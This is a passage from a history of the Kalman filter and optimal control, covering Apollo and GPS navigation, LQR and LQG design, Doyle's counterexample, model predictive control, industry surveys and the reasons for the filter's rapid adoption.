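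Jazwinski and Bailie's rule would have responded to the same residual by raising q. A large residual can come from a bad reading or a bad model, and a single one isn't enough to tell which. The NASA advice therefore includes safeguards that don't come from estimation theory. People on the ground should be able to override the editing test, enlarge the covariance matrix without changing the estimate, and send new settings to the spacecraft. The computer should also keep a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the filter started, so that the filter can restart from it.

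### Rounding errors and factorised covariance

Potter's square root had dealt with rounding on Apollo. A later method, which doesn't require the computer to take square roots, splits the covariance matrix into P = UDUᵀ, where U has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it, and D is diagonal. In the earlier example of an object moving along a line, the predicted position and velocity had variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The rows of U are then (1, 1) and (0, 1), and both diagonal entries of D are 1. As long as the diagonal entries of D stay positive, no combination of errors can have a negative variance.

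In *A Numerical Comparison of Discrete Kalman Filtering Algorithms*, Thornton and Bierman (1976) tested several versions of the filter on a simulated approach to a planet. Both the ordinary version and one that engineers had modified to be more stable were numerically unstable. Rounding errors could grow large enough to hide serious faults in the model and give a misleading picture of the filter's accuracy, so an engineer adjusting Q might be treating the wrong fault. Thornton and Bierman found that their U-D method avoided this instability and was computationally efficient.

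Factorisation needs no new statistics, because with perfect arithmetic it gives exactly the same answer as Kalman's equations. *Numerical Aspects of Different Kalman Filter Implementations* (Verhaegen and Van Dooren, 1986) analysed how rounding errors build up in the ordinary filter and three alternatives, nearly 18 years after Apollo 8 had carried a square-root filter to the Moon.

### Aircraft, missiles and satellites

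The filter spread while engineers were still working out these repairs. AGARD's 1970 textbook has a chapter, with Schmidt as first author, on the guidance system of the C-5, a large military transport aircraft. Other chapters cover inertial navigation on aircraft and navigation at sea.

An *inertial navigation system* measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to find velocity and position. It needs no outside signals, but its errors grow over time. A constant accelerometer error of one thousandth of the Earth's gravity puts the position off by about 18 metres after one minute and 440 metres after five. A Kalman filter can use occasional outside measurements to estimate and correct the system's errors.

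By 1989, this had become the usual way to combine navigation instruments. AGARD's *Kalman Filter Integration of Modern Guidance and Navigation Systems* (1989) includes lectures on the Tornado combat aircraft and on a British system that combined inertial navigation with GPS. The British filter estimated 14 errors in the inertial system and two in the GPS receiver. These 16 state variables require a covariance matrix with 136 distinct numbers, compared with 21 for a spacecraft's position and velocity. According to the lecturers, practical systems usually ran a deliberately simplified, suboptimal filter, and designing the simplification was the hardest part.

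A lecture by Oddvar Hallingstad of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment describes how his team designed a Kalman filter for the Penguin anti-ship missile, carried by the F-16 fighter. The missile had a cheap inertial system with accelerometer errors of around one thousandth of gravity. Before launch, the filter compared the missile's velocity readings with those of the aircraft's much better system and estimated how far the missile's axes were out of line. The team first designed the filter as if everything were linear, then designed a preprocessor to make the linear assumptions hold. Finally, they tested the system in the field, including on flights with the missile still attached to the aircraft, and judged the whole design by those tests.

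GPS depends on the filter. A receiver works out its position from the satellites' positions and clock readings, and a clock error of ten billionths of a second shifts a measured distance by 3 metres. *The Navstar GPS master control station's Kalman filter experience* describes how a filter on the ground estimates every satellite's orbit and clock error for broadcast to users. When a satellite fired its engine to adjust its orbit, it had to go out of service until the new estimates were good enough. In one year, the control station cut that time from four days to under twelve hours by planning the burns better, improving the model of the satellite's path, and managing the filter more carefully.

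### What NASA's handbook says about present practice

Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook, whose second edition appeared in 2025, collects what NASA's navigators had learned over half a century but often not written down. In its foreword, the engineer Robert Bishop calls the extended Kalman filter (EKF) an "ad hoc algorithm" and its tuning "largely an art form". He adds that many, if not most, engineers who use Kalman filters don't fully understand the mathematics or the assumptions. Yet the editors wrote in the preface to the first edition, in 2018, that NASA had used extended filters on dozens of Gemini- and Apollo-era missions, well over a hundred Shuttle flights and numerous robotic missions "without a failure ever attributed to an EKF".

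That is a strong record, but it includes only failures that people attributed to the filter, not every time a filter was wrong. For example, Apollo 8's filter wrongly predicted a crash into the Moon, but the flight did not depend on it. Backup trajectories, restarts and manual overrides also keep bad estimates from causing the loss of a spacecraft. The record is therefore stronger evidence for using these filters under supervision than for the algorithm alone.

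Mathematical guarantees came only after the crewed flights to the Moon were over, and they covered only part of what engineers were doing. In the late 1970s, Safonov and Athans's *Robustness and Computational Aspects of Nonlinear Stochastic Estimators and Regulators* gave sufficient conditions for an extended Kalman filter not to diverge even when its model is wrong. The result applies to filters with constant gains, whereas the filters on Apollo kept recalculating theirs.

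Engineers could go ahead without such proofs because they had other ways to find mistakes. They knew the laws of motion well enough to simulate a flight in detail, and during the flight they could check the filter's last prediction against each new measurement. Bishop warns that many of the tools the Apollo and Shuttle navigators relied on seem to have been "lost in time". These tools include repeated simulation with random errors, budgets that trace the total error to its sources, and tests of how much the result changes when an assumption is wrong. Bishop writes that without them, engineers can start a mission too confident in the filter's estimates.

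## Optimal control, which spread more slowly

A Kalman filter can estimate where a spacecraft is, but someone still has to decide when to fire the engine and for how long. In 1960 Kalman also published a theory of optimal control for making such decisions. *Kalman 1960*, an account of that year's work, ranks it in importance with the filter and his general theory of linear systems. Engineers adopted optimal control more slowly than the filter. Some objected to how it defined the best controller, and in 1978 a two-page note showed that such a controller could fail because of a 1% error in its model.

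### What an input can change

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman set out to find laws of control that hold for any machine, much as Claude Shannon had found general laws of communication. Among other questions, he asked which intrinsic properties of a machine limit how well anyone can control it.

The first such property is *controllability*. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some input can bring every state variable to its desired value in finite time.

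Suppose one heater warms two identical rooms equally, and both rooms lose heat at the same rate. Turning the heater up or down changes both temperatures by the same amount, so if one room starts 2 degrees warmer, no heater setting can change how fast the gap closes. The system therefore isn't controllable. If the second room instead loses heat twice as fast as the first, it will have lost more of the early heat by the end, while the latest heat will still be in both rooms. An engineer can then bring both rooms to the right temperature at the same moment by choosing when to heat.

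Kalman gave a test for this. Write the system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x holds n state variables and u is a single input. A holds the rates at which the state changes by itself, and the column B describes how the input acts on each variable. The system is controllable if none of the columns B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, is a combination of the others. For the identical rooms, B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1), which is B with its sign reversed. With the draughty room, AB is (−1, −2), so the two columns are independent and the system is controllable.

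Observability, which the filter needs, is the counterpart of controllability. Suppose a single thermometer reads the average temperature of the two rooms. If the rooms are identical, its readings never reveal the difference between their temperatures. If one is draughty, the average combines a fast decay and a slow one, from which an engineer can work out both temperatures. Kalman proved that this correspondence, called *duality*, is general. Exchanging inputs with outputs and reversing time turns any question about controlling a linear system into one about observing another system.

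Kalman (1963) therefore warned in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that experiments comparing inputs with outputs reveal only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. An engineer who tested the identical rooms using only the heater and the averaging thermometer would conclude that there was one room.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Many different inputs can steer a controllable system to its target. The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over all future time:

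J = ∫₀^∞ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x holds the deviations from the desired values. Q and R, which earlier stood for noise covariances, are now tables of weights that the designer chooses.

Suppose x is the number of degrees by which a single room is too warm, and u is a change in the heating, measured by how many degrees an hour it would add. Deviations die away by themselves, so dx/dt = −x + u. Let the weights be 3 on the squared temperature error and 1 on the squared heating change. The feedback rule is u = −Lx, where L is the gain. If the room starts 1 degree too warm, the deviation after t hours is e^(−(1+L)t), and the total cost is

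J = (3 + L²) / (2(1 + L))

The cost is 1.5 with no feedback and falls to 1 with a gain of 1. With a gain of 3, it is 1.5 again, because the extra control effort adds as much to the cost as the quicker return removes. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to the gain L is zero. This gives L² + 2L − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is L = 1.

For several variables, the designer solves the *Riccati equation*

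AᵀS + SA − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q = 0

for the matrix S, and the gain is L = R⁻¹BᵀS. For the room, this is −2S − S² + 3 = 0, so S and L are both 1. S also gives the lowest possible cost from a starting state x, which is xᵀSx.

The same quadratic gave the steady variance of Kalman and Bucy's filter for a signal that decays at this rate, with disturbances of strength 3 and measurement noise of strength 1. Because of duality, a program that designs filters can also design regulators.

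Kalman proved that, for suitable weights, a controllable system has exactly one best rule. The rule is linear, has constant gains, and keeps the system stable. This simplicity depends on squaring the deviations. Kalman noted that other penalties would raise no new theoretical difficulty, but that the best rule would then almost always be nonlinear and might be completely impractical to calculate.

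### Where the weights come from

The example gave a squared degree three times the weight of a squared unit of heating. No fact about the room requires that ratio, and a different ratio would give a different regulator.

| Weight on temperature error | Best gain | Minutes for a deviation to shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 69 |
| 15 | 3 | 35 |
| 99 | 9 | 14 |

In this example, every positive gain L is optimal for the weight L² + 2L, so calling a gain optimal doesn't distinguish it from any other positive gain. Designers usually choose some weights, simulate the result, and adjust the weights until the response looks right. The theory still saves them work when a system has many gains, because a few weights determine a set of gains that work together.

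The Ames engineers had also chosen squared error partly for convenience. But an error in estimated position is a distance in kilometres that engineers can check against ground tracking. The best regulator also depends on the relative weights given to position and velocity, while the best estimator, as Potter and Stern had proved, does not.

Under duality, the 3 that is a weight in the regulator becomes the strength of a disturbance in the filter. Engineers often had to guess that strength, but it is a fact about the world, and the filter's residuals provide evidence about whether the guess was right. No measurement of the room can show that the regulator's weight is wrong, because the weight is a preference.

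In *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory* (1973), Foss, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, called the usual cost function arbitrary and often partly fictitious, and described the resulting control as "arbitrary optimal".

### Joining the regulator to the filter

The regulator needs the true state, but a real system has only a few noisy instruments, so engineers give the regulator the Kalman filter's estimate instead. They call the combination an *LQG controller*, after the linear system, the quadratic cost and the Gaussian noise. According to the *separation principle*, no other controller has a lower expected cost. One engineer can design the filter without knowing the weights in the cost, and another can design the regulator without knowing how noisy the instruments are.

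The room example shows why this works. If the estimated deviation is x̂ and its variance is P, the expected value of 3x² is 3x̂² + 3P. The heating can't change P, because the filter's prediction includes any known change in heating, which therefore adds no uncertainty. The designer can ignore the 3P and treat the estimate as the true temperature, which gives u = −x̂.

*On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2022) lists the standard assumptions. The system must be linear and the cost quadratic. The noise must be Gaussian and white, with known covariances, and every input must be known. The last assumption is easy to overlook. The filter uses the controller's commands to predict the next state, so its prediction will be wrong if, for example, a heater delivers more or less heat than commanded.

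### A methanol plant

By 1973 chemical engineers had published scores of papers on optimal control. Foss thought they had been working on the wrong problems. In his view the theory lagged behind what industry needed, although people often said that industry lagged behind the theory.

Foss's example was a methanol plant. To limit the build-up of inert gas, operators release some gas from the reactor loop and burn it in the furnace that prepares the plant's feed gas. Releasing more gas changes the furnace's temperature, which changes how much steam the boilers make. The steam drives the compressors, so the flow through the reactor changes too. Some of these effects are slow, with a lag of 20 minutes in the furnace alone. Nobody knows exactly how much carbon has built up on the furnace's catalyst, and the amount keeps changing.

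A plant like this has at least 40 to 60 interacting variables, and its operators can measure only a few. Yet nearly all published designs assumed that every state variable could be measured without error. A Kalman filter could estimate the unmeasured ones, but Foss objected that it would need as many variables as the process. With 40 state variables, the filter's covariance matrix alone has 820 distinct numbers. The filter also needs noise covariances, which Foss considered hard to determine and often fictitious.

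Foss thought the central problem was deciding which variables to measure, which valves to adjust, and which measurements should control which valves. The theory took those decisions as given. Foss also cited Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran, who had pointed out in 1971 that an optimal system could become unstable if one of its gains dropped to zero. A gain can drop to zero when an instrument breaks, which happens in chemical plants.

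Most plants used separate loops, each with one measurement and one valve. The usual device was the *PID controller*, which adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error's accumulated total (its integral), and one to its rate of change (its derivative). Suppose someone opens a window, which cools the room by 2 degrees an hour. The regulator with a gain of 1 has only the proportional term, and it leaves the room 1 degree too cold. An integral term keeps adding heat until the error is gone, without anyone having to measure the draught. Foss wrote that an experienced designer could find adequate settings for a single loop by hand in a few minutes, but that classical theory gave almost no guidance when many loops affected one another.

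Foss's critique was of chemical engineers who had copied methods from spacecraft control, and a note about the author said that Foss's own papers were among those at fault. Foss still thought that LQG could usefully guide the design of process controls once somebody had adapted it to their special problems.

### Doyle's counterexample

Spacecraft and aircraft engineers had better models than chemical engineers, but no model is exact. An aircraft's control surfaces, for example, have more effect at high speed than at low speed. To find how much error of this kind a loop can tolerate, engineers multiply the control signal by a factor m and see how far m can move from 1 before deviations grow. The range of safe values is the *gain margin*.

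According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, a loop with the regulator alone stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor m from ½ upwards, provided the cost contains no products of state and input. The loop also tolerates an added phase lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. In 1977 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended these guarantees to systems with several inputs. The guarantees assume that the regulator receives the true state, so they might not hold when it receives a filter's estimate instead.

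Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words: "There are none." John Doyle had done the work for Honeywell, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. The proof is a system with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Without control, both variables grow. The same random disturbance w, of strength σ, acts on both. The instrument measures only x₁, with noise v of strength 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², added up over time.

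Tu (2017) works through the two Riccati equations. The regulator multiplies both estimates by the same gain f, and the filter corrects both estimates by the same gain d times the residual:

u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If q and σ are both 60, each square root is 8 and both gains are 10.

Now let the real system respond to mu while the filter's model still assumes u. The two states and their two estimates then change as combinations of terms of the form e^(st), where s is a solution of

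s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m) = 0

The system can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. The last one is 1 when the model is exact, 0 when m is 1.01, and negative beyond that. So an input 1% stronger than the model assumes brings the loop to the edge of instability. If the input is weaker than assumed, the loop becomes unstable only when m falls below about 0.93.

With the same gain of 10 but exact knowledge of both states, the equation is

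s² + (10m − 2)s + 1 = 0

and the loop is stable for every m above 0.2. So adding the optimal filter to the optimal regulator reduces the tolerated increase from unlimited to 1%.

In general, the tolerated increase is 1/(df). If both gains are 10,000, it is one part in 100 million. Neither gain can be less than 4, so the tolerated increase is at most 1/16, or 6.25%, for any choice of q and σ. The filter is optimal for its model, but its predictions rely on the assumed effect of the controller's commands, and here a small error in that effect removes the narrow margin of stability.

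Doyle pointed out that the margin shrinks as the assumed disturbance grows or the weight on control effort falls. Designers had often made those changes to try to make a system less sensitive to errors. Adding process noise can keep a filter from diverging, but in Doyle's system, adding more of the kind of noise he assumed makes the loop more fragile.

The note also suggested addressing this problem by adding suitable fictitious noise when designing the filter. Suppose the designer assumes that the disturbance acts only on x₂, where the control acts, with a strength of 2,400. The filter's gains become 12 and 60, and with the same regulator, the loop is stable for any m from about 0.46 to 1.41. The filter is no longer the best for the real noise, but the controller can now withstand a realistic error in the model.

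Not every LQG controller is fragile. If the heated room has disturbances of strength 3 and measurement noise of strength 1, the filter and regulator gains are both 1, and the equation for the combined loop is s² + 4s + 3 + m = 0. The loop is stable for every positive m. Doyle's result means that a designer can't infer robustness from optimality and has to check each design separately, as engineers using older methods already did. The LQG lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) likewise notes that the method produces a controller very easily, and advises students to spend the time saved on verifying that it is a good one.

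### Robust control and aircraft

*Robust control* makes this check part of the design. The designer specifies how wrong the model might be and looks for one controller that works for every system within that range. If Doyle's system had to be stable for every m between 0.8 and 1.2, the original LQG design would fail and the one with fictitious noise would pass.

Problems with *adaptive control*, in which the controller adjusts its own gains during operation, also drew attention to robustness. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) cites the stability problems associated with the crash of an X-15, a NASA rocket plane, among the events that showed the need for rigorous robustness measures and well-defined tests. The X-15's controller was adaptive, so the crash is not evidence against LQG.

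Optimal control did find users in aerospace. Bernhardsson and Åström mention the space programme and aircraft design, where good models are often available. They also list reasons for its popularity: it handles several inputs and outputs together, a computer can do much of the design, and it shows the best performance that any controller could achieve under the same assumptions. Knowing that limit is useful even to an engineer who then builds a simpler controller.

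Commercial aircraft still use a simpler method than optimal control. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that they fly with PID loops whose gains change with flight conditions, although engineers use advanced methods extensively to design and verify these loops. The paper attributes the continued use of PID at least partly to certification, which makes any new flight control system slow and expensive to approve.

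### Model predictive control

The chemical industry eventually adopted another form of optimal control, *model predictive control* (MPC), on a large scale. A computer uses a model to predict how the plant will respond to different sequences of inputs over the next several steps. It finds the sequence that best meets a chosen objective within the plant's limits, applies only the first input, and repeats the calculation after the next measurement.

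Suppose a tank holds 8 cubic metres of liquid and must never hold more than 10. A batch of 4 will arrive during the third minute, and the pump can remove at most 1 a minute. If the pump starts when the batch arrives, the level will reach 8 − 1 + 4 = 11. A predictive controller calculates this in advance and starts the pump a minute earlier, so the level peaks at 10. The linear-quadratic regulator can't represent the limit on the level or the limit on the pump. Its designer can only increase a weight, which doesn't guarantee that the level will stay low enough.

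Samad and colleagues write that MPC came from industrial practice, not academic research. *Teaching MPC* (2021) traces the idea back at least to academic work by Propoi in 1963 and Lee and Markus in 1967. Both accounts can be right, since academics may have published the principle before companies developed a usable method. *Teaching MPC* adds that the idea is simple to explain and that the mathematics of a linear-quadratic version is no harder than that of standard PID design methods.

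MPC usually works alongside PID. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) explains that PID loops keep measured quantities at their targets, but large economic gains usually require another layer that chooses those targets. In petrochemical plants, engineers often combine MPC with a detailed model that calculates the best operating point. The society reports that MPC has been standard in various industries since the 1980s, and that one major vendor has counted more than 1,000 installations. Samad and colleagues cite a survey by Qin and Badgwell that found several thousand applications by 2003, mostly in refining, petrochemicals and chemicals.

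Kalman's work is still part of this technology. Linear-quadratic MPC keeps the regulator's quadratic cost and adds limits. The IEEE society also lists Kalman filtering among the methods that plants use successfully to infer quantities they can't measure directly, one of the needs Foss described.

### What practitioners rate highly

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members which methods had made a high impact in practice, and 66 replied. The table combines figures from Samad and colleagues and from a newsletter (IFAC, 2019).

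| Method | High impact so far | Low or no impact so far | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| System identification (building models from data) | 65% | 5% | 72% |
| Estimation and filtering | 64% | 11% | 63% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

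An earlier survey of 23 respondents had similar results, with PID ranked first and MPC second, according to Thapliyal's personal blog. The 2018 survey is still the one on the committee's list (IFAC, *Achievements and Publications*), and no newer edition appears in its January 2026 newsletter (IFAC, 2026).

These figures are the opinions of committee members, not counts of working controllers. The survey also has no separate entry for LQR or LQG, so it can't show how often engineers use them. Among respondents with an aerospace background, 36% (about five of 14) said robust control had had a high impact, compared with only 9% (about three of 34) of those from the process industries. For MPC, the figures were close to 60% in both groups.

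Samad and colleagues suspect that the survey understates the impact of advanced methods, because companies often keep successful uses secret and specialists know little about other industries. They also give practical reasons why a method that works in one industry may not work in another. Engineers can start designing a flight controller from the equations of motion, but usually have to build a model of a chemical process from data. A reactor may make tens of millions of dollars' worth of product a year, enough to justify keeping an engineer on site to adjust its controller. A car maker can't assign an engineer to each of hundreds of thousands of identical cars, and would have to recall them to change their controllers after sale.

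Contact between researchers and industry has also declined. In the 1960s most leaders of the IEEE Control Systems Society came from industry, but Samad and colleagues found that none did from 2011 to the time of their study. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* reports that PID and MPC were still the most widely used methods in industry in 2025, and that the field still lacks an agreed set of tests for comparing controllers.

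## Why the uptake was fast

Engineers simulated a lunar flight with Kalman's filter within two years of its publication. Chemical engineers were still finding little use for the optimal control theory he published in the same year more than a decade later. There are at least six possible explanations for the filter's speed:

- Engineers had already specified the problem when the theory arrived.
- Digital computers had just become good enough to run it.
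- The lunar programme supplied money and a deadline.
- Stanley Schmidt, who knew the problem and could follow the theory, brought them together.
- The mathematics was close to the least squares that engineers already used.
- Engineers could test the method cheaply by simulation.

All six advantages were present at Ames to some extent, so we can't tell from the Ames case which of them mattered. Other theories had only some of them, and several people had found something close to the filter before Kalman.

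### The earlier discoverers

Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer, derived the Kalman filter in an article of 1880, according to *Thiele*, a book that includes papers by Anders Hald and Steffen Lauritzen. The article deals with a quantity that takes small random steps and is measured with an imperfect instrument, like the drifting voltage in the earlier example. It had no English translation until that book appeared, more than a century later. *T.N. Thiele's contribution to statistics* (Hald, 1979) credits him with another early advance, the basic principle of one-way analysis of variance, a way to test whether several groups differ by more than chance.

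For a single quantity, each update takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so a lack of computers doesn't explain why the method had so little effect. More probably, nobody needed it, because an astronomer working through a finished set of observations has no use for a new estimate after each one.

Kailath writes that engineers soon recognised and applied Peter Swerling's 1958 method, especially a group at Bell Laboratories who added ideas of their own. Bell was tracking satellites at the time. *Orbit Determination and Prediction, and Computer Programs*, by Claus, Blackman and Halline, describes programs from about 1963 that estimated an orbit from each pass over a tracking station and combined the estimates statistically.

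But Kalman's version became the one that engineers learned. By about 1964 even RAND, where Swerling had written his memorandum, had issued one by F. T. Smith on the equations for a "Kalman filter". Kailath's account suggests that Kalman's version spread partly because universities were starting to teach state-space theory, and lecturers could easily add a filter that estimated states without first teaching Wiener's theory. According to *Obituaries* (2001), Swerling's lasting reputation rests instead on a 1954 report that sorted radar targets into classes for calculating the chance of detecting them.

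Swerling did not concede the point. In *Modern state estimation methods* (1971), he argued that every result of linear filter theory is a special case of what least squares can give. Kailath addressed a different question, who had explicitly worked out the general case, and credited Kalman.

Other researchers reached the same or related results. At Johns Hopkins, Carlton, Follin and Hanson had found algorithms of the same type for special cases. In Moscow, the physicist Ruslan Stratonovich independently obtained Kalman's equations in 1960. The animal breeder C. R. Henderson was developing a related theory of prediction during the 1950s, and IMS Bulletin's *Terence's Stuff* (2013) remarks that many things turn out, in hindsight, to be examples of his kind of predictor. *The Philosophy, Principles, and Practice of Kalman Filter since Ancient Times* (Ananthasayanam and Bharadwaj, 2011) attributes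 disputes over who was first to the large number of competent people at work.

The proof that the filter is stable was more clearly Kalman's own, and Kailath reports that Kalman often described this proof, not the algorithm, as his main contribution. It shows that if the system is controllable and observable, the effects of a bad starting estimate and of rounding errors die out. In the drifting-voltage example, where the gain settles at ½, each reading halves what remains of the starting error, so an error of 8 volts shrinks to less than 0.01 volts after ten readings.

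However, this theorem can't explain the quick uptake. It requires process noise that reaches every part of the state, and both the Ames simulation and the Apollo programs left process noise out.

### A problem the theory fitted

Wiener's theory starts from a signal's covariances over time, and Kalman's from a model of how the state changes. Kailath shows that a step-by-step calculation can be equally efficient from either starting point, so the choice should depend only on which information an engineer already has. Many people thought this difference was the chief reason for the filter's success, because they believed an efficient step-by-step calculation needed a model like Kalman's.

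Engineers working on a flight to the Moon had the law of gravity but no past flights from which to estimate covariances.

They also had a method with a gap that the filter could fill. Battin begins with a procedure that uses no statistics. Each angle measured between a star and a planet gives one equation for the spacecraft's six deviations from its planned path, so six angles taken at different times determine all six. The procedure cannot use a seventh angle, although extra angles would reduce the error. Least squares could use them, but in its usual form it required solving the whole problem again whenever an angle was added.

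Even so, the problem was not fully specified before Kalman's theory arrived. The Ames group chose its measurements and its criterion partly for convenience. But the law of motion, the one part that would have taken decades to supply, was already known.

Optimal control is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for the Kalman filter. It had the same author and much the same funding and computers, but its criterion was less settled, because nobody can show by measurement that a regulator's weights are wrong.

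The comparison is imperfect because the two theories also used their models differently. A controller acts on the system rather than just estimating its state, and Doyle showed that this can make a small error in the model much more dangerous. Optimal control also did better in aerospace, where models were good, than in chemical plants, where they were poor. The slower uptake therefore can't be due to the criterion alone, since a usable specification also needs a model accurate enough for the job.

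### Computers, and a theory too general for them

Stratonovich's theory was broader than Kalman's. It covers nonlinear systems and tracks the whole probability distribution of the state, not just an estimate and its covariance. Engineers still preferred Kalman's, which suggests that generality was not what they wanted most.

The earlier example, in which a reading of 103 metres moved an estimate from 100 to 102.4, helps show why they couldn't simply use it. If both errors are Gaussian, the combined distribution is Gaussian too, so its mean and variance describe it completely. The same is true after every later reading.

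Now suppose the instrument is sometimes faulty, faulty readings have a much larger variance, and nobody can tell which readings are faulty. After one reading, the distribution is a mixture of two bell curves, one for a sound reading and one for a faulty one. After two readings, it is a mixture of four. After 20, the number of sightings in the Ames simulation, an exact filter would have to keep 2²⁰ curves, more than a million.

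When the laws of motion are nonlinear, usually no finite set of numbers describes the probability distribution of the state exactly. A computer can store an approximation as probabilities at points on a grid. With six state variables and only 20 points for each, that takes 20⁶, or 64 million numbers. Kalman's filter needs 27, and the Apollo computer had 2,048 words of erasable memory. No budget of the 1960s could have provided enough memory for the grid, so engineers used Kalman's narrower theory and approximated the curves by straight lines.

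Computers also influenced the theory. Kailath explains that Kalman's step-by-step version of the filter came before the continuous one partly because control theorists of the mid-1950s were studying systems that included digital computers. In 1970 IEEE Spectrum noted that the filter "lends itself to digital-computer solutions". The IBM 704 at Ames ran its simulation ten times faster than real time.

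Better computers reduced the need for the filter in some places, though. A large machine on the ground could process observations in batches, so the case for updating after every observation was strongest aboard a spacecraft. Ames hosted a symposium on trajectory estimation in October 1966, and NASA (1966) published its abstracts and a transcript. Larry Dungan, of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, reported that the "Bayes method" used for the Gemini flights had proved satisfactory. Frank Ditto of IBM described the process as a sequence of batches.

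### Money and the deadline

Schmidt's group took on the navigation problem in 1959, before the lunar programme had a deadline or its later budget. According to SpaceRef, the group had a practical application by the summer of 1961. Kennedy had called for a landing at most a few months earlier, so little of the work can have been a response to his call.

However, the group had salaried engineers and an IBM 704, and NASA itself was created partly in response to Sputnik. The case therefore shows only that a small team inside an existing laboratory had enough money to adopt the filter, not that adoption needs no money.

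The large sums mattered more later. Kailath attributes much of the "incredible volume" of papers on the filter to the contracts and new graduate programmes that followed Sputnik and Apollo. He thinks this atmosphere often rewarded quantity and formal novelty over significance. But the programmes also trained a generation of control engineers who knew the filter, though Kailath regrets that many of them knew no other estimation theory.

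### The go-between and the familiar mathematics

In Song's account, Schmidt had difficulty understanding Kalman's paper but believed that it held the answer, though he is often described as seeing the theory's value at once. He evidently knew the problem much better than the theory. That was enough, because Kalman could come to Ames and explain the theory, while nobody outside the group could have supplied its detailed knowledge of the lunar flight.

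The meeting involved luck. Someone had to connect the theory to the problem, but it could have been someone other than Schmidt at Ames. Engineers at Bell Laboratories took up Swerling's method, and Battin's group at MIT was working on the same navigation problem as Ames.

Familiar mathematics probably helped engineers to trust and teach the Kalman filter once they had a reason to learn it. Battin's derivation from least squares, for example, gave them a short way into the theory. But familiarity doesn't explain why they adopted Kalman's method rather than Swerling's, since Swerling presented his as a form of least squares, while Kalman used the geometry of random variables.

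### Testing before anyone relied on it

*Applications of Kalman Filtering in Aerospace 1960 to the Present* (Grewal and Andrews, 2010) stresses that engineers had to prove the filter effective and reliable before Apollo could use it, because the astronauts' lives were at stake. Simulation made the early part of that proof easier. Engineers could simulate the same flight path many times with different instruments, and the results were informative because the simulated gravity was close to real gravity.

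Chemical engineers could simulate too, but a controller that works on a model built from plant data may be exploiting the model's mistakes.

Another advantage of the filter over a controller was that engineers could run it without acting on its output. That is why Apollo 8's false prediction of a crash into the Moon did no harm. Running an optimal controller this way can't fully test it, because the main question is what happens when the system responds to its commands.

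Even with simulation, some of the passage into use was slow. At the 1966 symposium, five years after the Ames report, three engineers from Goddard described applying the filter to data from IMP, a scientific satellite. The filter performed well, but parts of the program still needed double precision and other refinements. The engineers presented the work as experience gained on the way to an operational program, not as a demonstration of what the filter could do.

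According to NASA's summary of the meeting, specialists understood the basic theory fairly well. Poor statistical models of the real disturbances held them back by making it hard to say how accurate an estimate was. Roger Bourke of JPL, for example, was trying to infer small forces on the Mariner spacecraft from records of how the spacecraft turned; a simulation could not reveal forces that its programmers had left out.

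### What if Kalman had not published?

By the end of 1961, Swerling, Stratonovich and Battin had each derived a recursive method. TRW, an American aerospace contractor, had been processing tracking data sequentially since 1958, according to David Morrison's abstract for the 1966 symposium.

People seem to find several solutions to a well-specified problem. If so, Kalman's theory may have saved Apollo less time than the usual story implies. Even losing two or three years would not necessarily have delayed the flights, because Apollo 8 flew seven years after the Ames report, and Apollo navigated between the Earth and the Moon mainly by ground tracking.

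The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the number of people named. Battin credited Kalman with the step-by-step formulation, so we can't tell from Battin's derivation what MIT would have done without it. It is unclear from Morrison's abstract how closely TRW's early methods resembled the filter. Swerling's method is the best evidence, because it was published before Kalman's and people used it.

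A defender of Kalman's importance can reply that a theory that fits many problems saves work each time somebody meets a new one, so the saving appears in later applications rather than the first. In an article published 33 years after Kalman's paper, the mathematics writer Barry Cipra quotes a practitioner named Morton, who said that without the filter "you'd have to reinvent the wheel every time", probably by devising a separate algorithm for each application.

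There is good evidence that the method spread. At the 1966 symposium Alan Friedlander described using optimal linear estimation to predict the paths of two comets, Encke and D'Arrest. From observations of Encke's seven appearances between 1931 and 1961, he found that its orbital period was shrinking by about 0.02 days per orbit, which would make a spacecraft miss by a large distance if planners ignored it. He calculated that a mission to either comet in the 1970s couldn't come within 10,000 kilometres unless astronomers observed the comet in the year of launch.

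NASA's *Theory and Application of Kalman Filtering* presented the method to designers of communications and control systems as a unified extension of least squares, Wiener filtering and other techniques. Aerospace America lists later uses, including weather forecasting, locating mobile phones and deciding when a returning capsule should release its parachutes.

Kalman's version was easy to apply to new problems because it had a standard form. An engineer with a new problem had to supply new matrices and a starting estimate, and could leave the rest of the program alone. This standard form would have been harder to replace than the first lunar application. Mathematical generality doesn't quite explain the fast uptake, since Kailath calls Kalman's algorithm somewhat more restricted than Swerling's, and Stratonovich's theory was more general than either.

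### How unusual was the speed?

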